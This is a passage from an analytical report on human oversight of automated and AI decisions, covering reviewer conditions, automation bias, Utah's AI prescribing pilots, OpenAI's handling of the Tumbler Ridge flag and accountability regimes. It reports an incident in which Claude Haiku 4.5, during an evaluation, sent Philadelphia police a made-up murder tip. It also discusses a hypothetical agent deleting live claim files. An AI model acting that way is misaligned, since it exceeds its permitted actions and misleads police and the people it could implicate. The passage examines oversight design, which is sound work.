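For the refusal, the most valuable check is probably for missing evidence, because the April payslip looks convincing until someone notices what the file lacks. A missing document is hard to spot because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. The agency could list the documents that a complete file should contain, so that the caseworker sees "employer's leaving date: not received".

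The reviewer should first consider alternatives to the deletion. If the agent can move the files to an archive for a small fee, nobody needs to be certain about the appeals or the pension system before it acts. An approval screen with only "yes" and "no" makes it harder to choose an alternative. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan and requiring a written justification for both high-risk approvals and rejections.

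IMDA also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, because people struggle with long logs. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, translates complicated commands into plain language, such as explaining that a command will back up a database without changing the original. This is useful, but the reviewer still relies on the system's own description of what it is about to do. If an agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake, so the reviewer of a deletion should look up the database's name in a source other than the agent.

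### Four conditions for the reviewer

Even a good list of checks is useless to a caseworker who can't open the file. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the agency's managers always reverse. A lack of choice also seems to affect how reviewers see themselves. In a drone-crash experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one.

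The reviewer needs epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough to know what to do and when. This includes knowing who is in control. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues explain that two helmsmen hadn't realised which station was steering, because the notice on the screen was too small.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and follow it through. She can lose it if she is exhausted, or if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. The EDPS's summary of the conditions reduces self-control to the freedom to override, which leaves out most of the problem of attention.

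Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests proper weight. Employers strongly influence these intentions. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's and tended to put the company's interests first. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring explanations can backfire, since a reviewer who must write a report after each override may decide not to override. The agency could also require reasons for some approvals.

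According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible. So if the agency hides the payslip from its caseworker, she can't review the case effectively, and the agency has no right to blame her for missing the holiday pay.

However, the conditions are hard to test. Many of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions, although they had the images, the expertise and the freedom to disagree. One could reply that automation bias may have weakened their access to the facts or their self-control, but then any missed error can count as proof that some condition was absent, and the agency learns this only after the miss. Sterz and colleagues accept that their terms are vague and that effectiveness is a matter of degree. The conditions are a good guide to designing the caseworkers' job, but the agency still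 has to measure how many errors they catch.

### Judging before the machine does

One way to reduce automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. The EDPS recommends this for tasks that aren't urgent, and Ghanem makes it a condition of valid approval. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Sterz and colleagues describe the effect as partial and report that people liked the system less.

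A full review takes time because the caseworker has to do the work that the model was supposed to save her. In a quicker version, she would enter only the date the claimant's job ended before the screen shows a recommendation. If she enters a date in March and the recommendation is based on the job continuing into April, the system can flag the contradiction. On her fiftieth claim of the day, though, she might still type the date of the last payslip without thinking.

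Nobody can judge an agent's command before seeing it, so this measure has to change for agents. The person who assigns the task could write down beforehand which files the agent may need to touch. If she wrote "duplicate files only", a proposal to delete 400,000 claim files would stand out.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the machine

Like a second model trained on the same past decisions, a reviewer who relies on the model's summary may repeat its mistakes. Ghanem describes the problem with a formula adapted from older research on software failure. For each type of claim, let b be the chance that the model gets it wrong, and t the chance that the caseworker misses the mistake. Then

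share of claims wrongly decided after review = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the claims that are hard for the model are also hard for the caseworker. Suppose 5% of claims involve holiday pay. The model gets 20% of them wrong and everything else right, so it is wrong about 1% of all claims. The caseworker misses 90% of these mistakes because she reads in the model's summary that the April payslip proves continuing work. She would miss only 30% of mistakes in other claims.

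In every 10,000 decisions, 90 wrong ones get past her, because all the model's mistakes are of the kind she is worst at spotting. An agency that multiplied the model's average error rate by her average miss rate over all claims, which is 33%, would expect only 33. If she checked the employer's leaving date instead of the summary, she would miss only 30% of the holiday pay mistakes, as she does with other mistakes, and 30 wrong decisions would get through.

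Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by her miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Here the ratio is 90% / 33%, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that her failures were independent of the model's. Organisations still have to try the measure out on their own reviewers. The best evidence for the underlying idea is still observational and comes from the Allegheny screeners, who had the county's own records and resisted many of the faulty scores.

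A second reviewer helps only if she is also independent. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from those who judge in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Two caseworkers who each independently caught 30% of errors would together catch 51%, at twice the cost. If both read the same summary, the second might add very little.

### Planted errors and override rates

Airport scanners sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real suitcase, and the operator learns immediately whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for human oversight of automated decisions. It is meant to measure how many threats operators catch and to keep them alert.

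Measuring how many errors caseworkers catch is the safer benefit for the agency. If it planted 100 wrong refusals a month among its 10,000 claims, reviewing them would take 15 hours of caseworkers' time, and the payment system would have to block any that a caseworker approved. If the caseworkers caught 30, their true catch rate would probably be between 21% and 40%. The figures for individuals would be far less reliable. A caseworker who caught three of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so a manager who disciplined her would mostly be punishing her for bad luck.

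The agency also has to plant mistakes like the ones the model makes. In the holiday pay example, mistakes planted at random across all claims would suggest that the caseworker catches two-thirds of mistakes, when she catches only a tenth of the model's. Old mistakes found through appeals would make a more realistic test, though they leave out the mistakes that nobody discovered.

Planted errors are less certain to make reviewers better. Ghanem cites research in which people watched a system more carefully when its reliability varied. But feedback after every case can make people more reluctant to object, so the agency should check whether its reviewers catch more errors.

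Many organisations will find it easier to count overrides. IMDA suggests that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short response time a sign of fatigue. The EDPS mentions an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the agency's own agreement rate, the figure means little without an error rate, because

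override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong and the caseworkers override 1%. In 10,000 claims, they may have caught all 100 errors, or they may have caught only 30 and wrongly changed about 70 sound recommendations.

Managers should avoid setting a target for overrides, which caseworkers could meet by changing claims at random. Comparing the override rate with the results of tests with planted errors is more useful. Crootof and colleagues point out that American railway regulations require companies to write down their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience. Under a similar rule, an agency that assumed a 90% catch rate when it bought its model would have to explain a measured rate of 30%.

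### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health begin writing new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians' oversight loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

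The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partially exempts the company from the usual rules for twelve months. Under its terms, the exemption isn't a state endorsement, and patients who are physically harmed can still use any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't waive.

The criteria for selecting decisions broadly support this design, since a mistake about acne cream is usually mild and the patient can stop using the cream. But a first stage of 100 patients with no serious errors would still be compatible with a serious error rate near 3%. If the AI makes a serious error with probability p, the chance of 100 patients without one is (1 − p)^100, which is still 5% when p is about 3%. By the same calculation, 500 patients without a serious error would be compatible with a rate near 0.6%.

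Those limits assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limits double to roughly 6% and 1.2%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may well miss some errors, so it would help if they chose a treatment independently for at least some of the first 100.

The early patients may also include too few unusual cases. Suppose that one patient in 200 has a rare condition that makes a certain cream dangerous. There is only a 39% chance that the first 100 patients include someone with the condition, and a 92% chance that the first 500 do. Physicians could test the AI on invented cases of this kind before it treats anyone. The record would also need to restart after any major change to the AI, because 500 good decisions by an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

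After the 500th patient, whether the review finds an error depends on how many cases the physicians sample. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and they would need to sample about 600 cases to get back to 95%. At 20 cases a week, reviewing even 300 would take 15 weeks, and patients would continue to get prescriptions in the meantime.

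A sample also protects the people outside it only if physicians find a problem and the company fixes it in time. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This should help physicians find more errors, but they would still need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Utah has set different terms for other drugs. In a pilot run by the company Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes as routine, guideline-based work. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is a good idea, because 250 correct renewals of one kind of drug are little evidence that the AI handles another kind correctly.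 Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still signed a letter of concern in April 2026, and the Department of Commerce answered the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Another company, Legion, must meet a numerical standard in its pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its AI's first 250 decisions, reviewed before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards. That permits at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Four in 250 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, and nine in 1,000 with about 1.6%.

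A written standard is better than letting the company decide when its AI has done well enough. But the standard gives a disagreement over a dose the same weight as a failure to notice that a patient is suicidal. Legion's AI must therefore also pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. This works only if the AI detects the problem or the patient knows to ask.

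### Appeals and nH Predict

An organisation might instead let decisions take effect and rely on people to appeal. Appeals have an advantage over advance approval, because the affected person often knows something that isn't in the file. The warehouse worker, for example, knows that the April payment was for holiday. Appeals also direct officials' time towards disputed decisions.

The American insurer UnitedHealth has a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the public Medicare programme, mainly for older people. The estates also alleged that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only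 about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same limitation. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

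Successful appeals overturned about 9.6% of all denials. The share of all denials that were wrong would be about one in ten if every unappealed denial was correct, and about eight in ten if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true share is probably somewhere in between, and appeal data alone can't narrow the range. Some reversals also happened because a doctor sent in better documents, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

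The agency can use these rates to roughly compare appeals with caseworker review. Suppose all 100 of its wrong decisions in a month are refusals, and caseworkers catch 30 before the letters go out. If the other 70 claimants appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates, about seven would get their money and 63 would not. Doubling the appeal rate would reduce the 63 to about 57, while raising the caseworkers' catch rate from 30% to 50% would reduce it to about 45. People who are wrongly refused may appeal more often than others, but they would have to appeal several times as often as assumed here to match the better review.

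Appeals also come too late for some harms. A patient who loses cover for nursing home care has to leave or start paying during the appeal, and a very ill patient may not be able to do either. People can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, and MIDAS sent its questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that many people never checked. If an agent deletes 400,000 claim files, the people who needed them may not find out until years later, when nobody can restore them.

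Severe or irreversible decisions therefore need human approval before they take effect, as well as a right of appeal. The organisation can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. If the agency kept paying existing claimants until their appeals were decided, a mistaken decision to stop a benefit would cause them some worry and paperwork, but they wouldn't lose a month's rent. The agency would lose money on those whose appeals failed, and some people would appeal only to keep the payments coming.

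A successful appeal can also help people who never appealed. When the warehouse worker wins hers, the agency can search for every other refusal based on a payslip dated after a job had ended and reopen those claims.

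## Who decides after a filter raises a flag

If an organisation does not act on a filter's flag, usually nobody receives written notice of a decision they could appeal, and the people who may be harmed never learn that anyone had a choice to make.

A flag brings a case to somebody's attention. The organisation then decides separately what to do, although some organisations combine the two steps, as HMRC did when it suspended Child Benefit at the start of each enquiry. In other systems a flag has no effect until a person acts on it. Suppose the benefits agency's filter flags the warehouse worker's refusal, but the letter goes out before a caseworker checks it. She loses a month's income, just as she would if a caseworker had read the file and approved the refusal. Leaving a flag alone can therefore be a consequential decision, and it sometimes affects people other than the person flagged.

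### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young Canadian. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to tell the police.

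Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, then killed herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

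On 26 February OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She wrote that the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities, in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted.

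O'Leary's statement about the new criteria is hard to evaluate because anyone who knows about the shooting will read the old messages differently. A better test would be to mix those messages with other flagged conversations, disguise the details, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which user went on to kill.

She also dates the changes to "the past several months". If the looser criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Her letter doesn't mention any such check.

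### Four layers

OpenAI's process has at least four parts that can fail separately.

| Layer | What it determines | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Which conversations a person sees | The system flagged the account |
| Reviewers' recommendation | What the conversations probably mean and what to do | Some staff urged a referral, according to the Journal's sources |
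| Authority above the reviewers | Whether to follow the recommendation | OpenAI made no referral; the two sides in court dispute who decided and why |
| Written referral standard | How strong the evidence must be | "Credible and imminent planning" |

The detection layer flagged the first account, and a more sensitive filter would only have sent more conversations to the same reviewers. A more sensitive filter might have helped with the second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the police had released the killer's name.

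The written standard may be the weakest part of the process. The attack came eight months after the review, so an employee who concluded in June that no attack was imminent could have been right. If so, everyone could have applied the standard correctly and still told nobody about a person who later killed.

OpenAI has also described the standard in different ways. O'Leary wrote of imminent "planning", while a spokeswoman told the Journal that the test was a credible and imminent "risk" of serious physical harm. An August 2025 blog post, which Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism, uses "imminent threat". These tests differ because someone can be a serious risk without typing a plan into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" but no longer expects users to spell out the target, means and timing.

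It isn't obvious how an attack eight months away could count as imminent. Perhaps the messages suggested a nearer danger, or perhaps OpenAI now interprets the word loosely. A clearer rule would be to refer any credible risk of serious violence, and to decide how quickly based on how imminent it is. A threat to attack tomorrow needs a call to the emergency services, whereas a vaguer one might go to a local police unit that can find out whether the person has access to guns.

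### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the September complaints allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The complaints also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. British Columbia's suit alleges more generally that company leaders rejected the reviewers' advice.

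OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. His denial contradicts the claim about Lehane but doesn't settle whether reviewers recommended a referral or who turned them down.

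Both sides agree that OpenAI flagged and reviewed the account, banned it and did not call the police. The Journal's account of an internal debate comes from unnamed sources and is milder than the complaints, because in it only "some" employees urged a referral. If a dozen people disagreed, a manager had to side with some of them. It would be much worse if the trained investigators agreed and somebody responsible for the company's image overruled them. No court has yet found that this happened.

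Forty-one lawsuits are now before the federal court in San Francisco, McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little under British Columbia's rules.

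On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The second argument seems to fit the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar better than the claim that OpenAI's staff kept quiet.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep the logs sealed. They should help outsiders judge the reviewers' decision, provided outsiders separate what the user wrote before the ban from what she wrote on the second account, which the reviewers never saw.

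### A duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, says that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users. He bases his argument on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the leading California case on psychotherapists' duty to protect others. In that case, a student told a university psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further steps to detain him. Two months later the student killed the woman. Nobody had warned her or her family. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger, or should have, must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim.

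OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That may be right under California law, but the moral argument doesn't depend on a licence. OpenAI had information that the school lacked, and passing it on would have taken very little effort.

British Columbia claims in its complaint that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). But according to the Journal, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Another warning might therefore have changed little. It seems at least as likely that officers who knew about the guns would have taken the messages more seriously than staff in California, who perhaps did not know about them. Police can still let a person go after a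 warning, as they did in *Tarasoff*.

The first argument against a broad duty is that real attackers are rare among the people a filter flags. Novelists, frightened students and people with intrusive thoughts also write about shootings. Suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. By Elkan's rule, OpenAI should then report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking, and nearly all the visits would be to harmless people. If a visit prevents only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%, which still means many needless visits.

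Those visits can do serious harm. Armed officers may frighten or injure someone in a mental health crisis, and a family may have to explain the visit to its neighbours. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs this distress, and users' privacy, against the risk of violence. Al-Sibai described users' anger at learning that the company scans conversations and may report them. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in a chatbot, some may not confide in anyone, though others may talk to a doctor instead.

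OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not said how many conversations it reviewed, how many referrals led to charges or how many of the people referred turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot estimate how often it refers harmless people or misses dangerous ones.

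One of the two examples it linked to is the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If those dates are right, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't have been one of the 200. The referral may well have protected a child, but no one has yet shown that it stopped a plot.

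A duty to report seems justified once a trained reviewer has read a conversation in context and found a credible threat to life. A duty triggered by the filter's flag alone would swamp the police. But a company could avoid the narrower duty by reviewing fewer conversations, so the law would also need to require prompt review of serious flags. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, goes further. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats, because at present "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from the product.

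### A father's medical photographs

American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 21,000 a month. OpenAI makes about 70 referrals a month over violence.

Kashmir Hill described an error of this kind in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she calls Mark, noticed that his small son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, an employee reviewed them, and Google disabled the account two days after he took the pictures. It also reported him, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

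Mark lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. He appealed and explained about the doctor, but Google refused to restore the account. The police examined his data and decided that no crime had occurred, but the investigator couldn't reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account after that decision. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had found another video in the account that they considered a problem.

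A person reviewed this flag before Google acted, so human approval alone did not prevent the mistake. The reviewer could see the image but not the nurse's request, and a picture taken for a doctor may look the same as one taken for an abuser. The medical record would have explained the picture, and Mark offered that explanation in his appeal.

Google also used one flag to make two decisions, reporting Mark and closing his account permanently. The law required a report if the picture looked like abuse, and the police were able to clear Mark because they could investigate. Closing the account was Google's own choice. It could have removed the pictures and let him download the rest of his data while the police investigated. Google might fairly reply that its rules are stricter than the criminal law the police apply, but then it should have told Mark which rule his photographs still broke once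 it knew why he had taken them.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, to indicate that it might have information about a murder, as Anderson reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and nobody decided to contact the police.

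Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a killer. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

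The police site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

The harm was small because the last filter happened to work, but a more plausible message might have sent a detective to question somebody who lived on that street. An organisation that lets an AI agent use the web has, perhaps without noticing, given it the means to report people. A fixed limit on submitting forms would have prevented this tip. Only a named employee should be able to send a report to the police. This requirement also helps with true reports, since a genuine warning typed into a public web form could end up in the spam folder too.

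### What an escalation rule should specify

An escalation rule sets out what happens between a flag and a final decision. It should first name who decides. OpenAI's April post says that trained staff assess flagged conversations and escalate the serious ones for deeper investigation, but it doesn't identify who makes the final decision on a referral. A sensible rule would let the investigator who has read the conversation make the referral. Because investigators make mistakes, a manager could overrule the investigator, but only after reading the same material and giving written reasons. Staff responsible for the company's public image should have no part in the decision.

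The rule also needs a deadline and a default action if nobody meets it. For a threat to life, the deadline might be a few hours, after which the case should go automatically to the next person in line. At the benefits agency, a flagged refusal could stay unsent until a caseworker has looked at it, with a provisional payment if that takes more than a week. With these defaults, a neglected flag causes less harm than it would if the organisation automatically closed the case or sent the letter.

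A company should reopen a closed case when a second account appears in the same name or when the standard changes. A company with thousands of old bans can't reread them all, but it can start with those where a reviewer recommended a referral and somebody decided against it.

The standard should state what evidence each action requires, since a reviewer can do more than ban an account or call the police. OpenAI can notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. Those options are better suited to users who may harm themselves than to users who threaten others, whose families may also be in danger. Banning an account requires less evidence than reporting someone, but it only stops the person from using that account and wouldn't remove a gun from their house.

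Reviewers should record decisions not to act as carefully as decisions to act. The record should include the flagged messages with the chatbot's replies, each reviewer's recommendation, the name of whoever decided, and the reasons. With this record, OpenAI could quickly show whether Lehane had any part in the decision, and the Brazilian court could read both sides of the conversation. The company could also check later how many users it had decided not to act on went on to harm someone, although it would hear about only some of those cases. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027 but, as Rijo points out, hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures. The most useful would be the numbers of flags, recommended referrals, overruled recommendations and confirmed threats.

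Finally, the person flagged needs recourse. OpenAI lets banned users appeal and says it reviews those appeals. Mark had an appeal too, so an appeal is of little use unless a different reviewer hears it, considers evidence from outside the account and explains the result. People should be able to retrieve their data while they wait, unless the data is illegal.

A company usually can't warn a suspect before it calls the police, because the suspect might then attack someone or destroy evidence. It can tell the person once the police agree that it is safe. If the report was wrong, the company should also send a correction to every agency that received it. The Brazilian farmer's messages passed from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and someone wrongly reported this way would have little chance of finding every copy alone.

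## How organisations assign accountability

An escalation rule determines who acts on a flag. Other people have already approved the system, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to hire, and somebody should answer for each of those choices too. OpenAI and the families suing it still disagree about who decided not to call the police. An organisation can prevent that kind of dispute by recording, before a system goes into use, who has the power to make each choice and must answer for it.

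### Seven choices that need an owner

The benefits agency could fill in the list like this.

| Choice | Owner | A question the owner should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting the use | Chief executive | Why let a model recommend refusals at all? |
| Setting thresholds | Head of benefit decisions | Why hold letters at 5% and not at 2%? |
| Staffing the review | Director of operations | How many planted errors do caseworkers catch in nine minutes a claim? |
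| Overriding a recommendation | Caseworker | Why did you accept the April payslip as proof of a job? |
| Stopping the system | Duty manager to stop it, chief executive to restart it | Why did it run for a week after the first complaint? |
| Explaining decisions | Head of claimant services | Can you tell this woman why she was refused? |
| Paying for harm | Head of benefit decisions, from her own budget | What did the refusal cost the claimant? |

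The person accountable for each choice should be someone who could have made it differently. The caseworker is accountable for only one of the seven choices, and only for the claims on her screen. If she can't open the payslip, she isn't really accountable for that one either, and the director of operations should answer for giving her a review she couldn't do. She still needs a quick way to tell the duty manager that late payslips keep leading to refusals. It would be her fault if she saw that pattern and didn't report it, but not if she missed it, because she handles only a tenth of the claims.

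Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A needless stop creates a backlog of about 500 claims a day, and caseworkers can clear some of those by hand. Somebody senior should vouch that the fault is gone before the system is restarted.

It matters which budget pays compensation for mistakes. If a central legal fund pays, the head of benefit decisions can raise the threshold from 5% to 25% and save her staff a lot of work, while another department covers the compensation.

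Separate owners can also make each other's work harder. Suppose the person who owns the threshold lowers it, and the number of flagged letters rises from 288 to 600 a month. At 40 minutes each, they take 400 of the caseworkers' 1,500 hours instead of 192. Every other claim gets less time, and the director of operations has to answer for hurried reviews that a colleague caused. So the agency also needs one person above both of them who answers for the whole process.

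### Singapore's division by function

IMDA's framework for AI agents divides responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems.

The framework's worked example comes from the Singapore office of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, which built three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, including for ensuring proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The developers build the application and its guardrails, and watch for changes in the underlying model. The staff who use the drafts check and approve them.

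PwC's scheme gives each task to the people who understand it, and the use case owner answers for the whole. But it suits draft reports better than benefit claims. A consultant can correct a bad draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a bad refusal goes to someone outside the organisation, and PwC's list doesn't say who explains a mistake to an outsider or pays for it. If the agency copied the scheme, its developers would also set the threshold as part of the guardrails. They may be the wrong people to do so, because the right number depends on how much a claimant's month without income should count.

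IMDA also recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", and recording on whose behalf it acted. If an agent deleted claim files, the agency could then find out which agent did it and who had sent it. IMDA adds that no user should be able to give an agent more authority than the user has.

However, the wording allows an agent to be tied to a supervising agent or a department instead of a person. An investigator who traces an agent to its supervising agent finds only another program, and a department can appear before a tribunal only by sending somebody. The agency should require every chain of responsibility to end with a named person.

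### Britain's senior managers

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry, requires firms to name the people who are accountable. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, must approve a firm's most senior executives. The firm must write a statement of what each one is responsible for.

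The regulators can punish a manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

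Suppose a lender's model misreads holiday pay as the benefits agency's model does, and the lender breaks the FCA's rules by refusing good customers. The FCA would look at what the head of lending knew, what she should have known, which reports she asked for and whether she delegated the work to competent people. If a test with planted errors had shown that reviewers caught only 30% of them, she would have to explain why she carried on. She would be no safer if she had never asked for a test, because she should have known she needed one. Robodebt's ministers were not held to a standard like this when they approved the scheme.

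HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry argue it is too harsh to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. The FCA replies that it can reasonably expect some understanding. That seems right, so long as it is the right kind of understanding. The head of lending needs to know what the model decides, how often it is wrong, whom its errors harm, and how to switch it off, but she doesn't need to know how a neural network adjusts its settings.

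The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks the regime doesn't give a full answer for AI, because firms increasingly use AI to replace human decisions altogether, and a tool may behave unreasonably even when its manager has taken every reasonable step. In that case the manager should escape punishment, but the firm should still compensate the customer. This should not excuse managers for errors they expected at a known rate.

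### A chief information officer's fine

One case under the regime has already involved a computer system that a bank bought from another company, although the system didn't use AI. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, built and run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group. The platform failed, many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal.

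The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing properly. Sabis depended on many subcontractors, and Abarca had relied on its assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank had enough evidence for them.
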